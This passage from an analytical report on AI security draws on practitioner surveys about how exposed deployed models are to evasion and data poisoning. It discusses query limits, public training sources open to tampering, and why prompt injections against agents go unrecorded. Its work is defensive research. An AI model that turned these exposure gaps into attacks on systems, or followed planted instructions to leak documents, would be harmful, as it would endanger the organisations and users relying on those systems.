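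If Moore is right, an air force with enormous resources chose one of the cheapest attacks on a model's input. Herpig allows for this in a separate passage, where a military unit alters inputs to avoid an autonomous weapon. An attacker's choice seems to depend more on the goal than on the budget. Someone who wants to protect a particular plane doesn't need a flaw in every copy of a model, and may be unable to get into the enemy's training environment.

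### What practitioners report

Surveys can reach companies that never publish their incidents. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning, mostly in the US and Europe, for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They asked participants which security problems were most pressing in their work, whether anyone had already circumvented their AI systems, and how likely they thought an attack was in the next 12 months. Some participants reported evasion and poisoning, but ordinary security problems, such as access control and botnets, seemed to worry people more.

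For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 what outsiders could do to their systems. Only 4.1% of the systems gave outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion, while 34.6% were open to black-box evasion. These figures measure how many systems outsiders had the opportunity to attack, not how many they had attacked.

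Many academic attacks would still have failed because they needed more queries than many systems allowed. Most of the black-box attacks in the review that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Among the practitioners, 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries and 15.6% allowed fewer than 100. About 29% allowed 100 or more, and roughly half of those set no limit. Limiting queries is a simple way to make attacks harder, although it does nothing against attacks that transfer from a surrogate model.

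Outsiders had no access to the training data in 71.6% of cases, but at least 42% of the practitioners in that group took some of their data from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it before they collected it. For 10% of the group, public sources supplied more than three quarters of the data. Of all participants, 48.1% also fine-tuned models that came from someone else.

Attacks on training may not need a well-resourced attacker. Breaking into a company's training environment may well be expensive, but many companies bring in outside material themselves, which an attacker could tamper with. It is much less clear whether attackers do this, and Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had done so through expired domains.

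The researchers recruited volunteers for both surveys, partly through their own contacts and online communities, and the participants described their own systems. The later survey took place in mid-2023, before agents were in wide use, so neither provides much evidence about planted instructions.

### Attacks that nobody notices

Incident records contain only what somebody noticed and reported. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), the AI Incident Database depends on submissions from journalists, users and researchers. When a phishing page gets past a filter, none of them has any reason to report it. The victim may discover the theft weeks later and blame a weak password.

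In 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate how likely they were to notice an attack, from 1 to 100. The answers were spread evenly around 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. The researchers concluded that the answers didn't provide enough information to analyse. Practitioners may be unable to answer the question, since they can't easily count the attacks they missed.

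Accidents may outnumber injections in the catalogue only because they are easier to notice. A company is likely to notice when an agent deletes its files by mistake, but an agent tricked into sending a document to a stranger may leave no unusual trace. Suppose that half of all accidents but only 1% of successful injections are recorded. The 62 incidents without an attacker would then represent 124 real ones, and the two injections would represent 200. The catalogue is good evidence that agents' mistakes cause harm, but because nobody knows the true percentages, it is poor evidence that injections rarely do.

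Records can also exaggerate the danger. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice. Such cases show that an attack is possible, but it may be unclear who would want to use it. Similarly, counts of planted instructions include attempts that never reached an agent.

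A company can estimate how much evasion it is missing by having people check a random sample of what its filter accepted. If 3,000 accepted emails include no phishing, the true share is probably below 0.1%, because a share of 0.1% would produce such a sample only about 5% of the time. A company that accepts a million emails a day could still be letting through nearly 1,000 phishing emails a day. A single message written for one employee would almost certainly not be in the sample.
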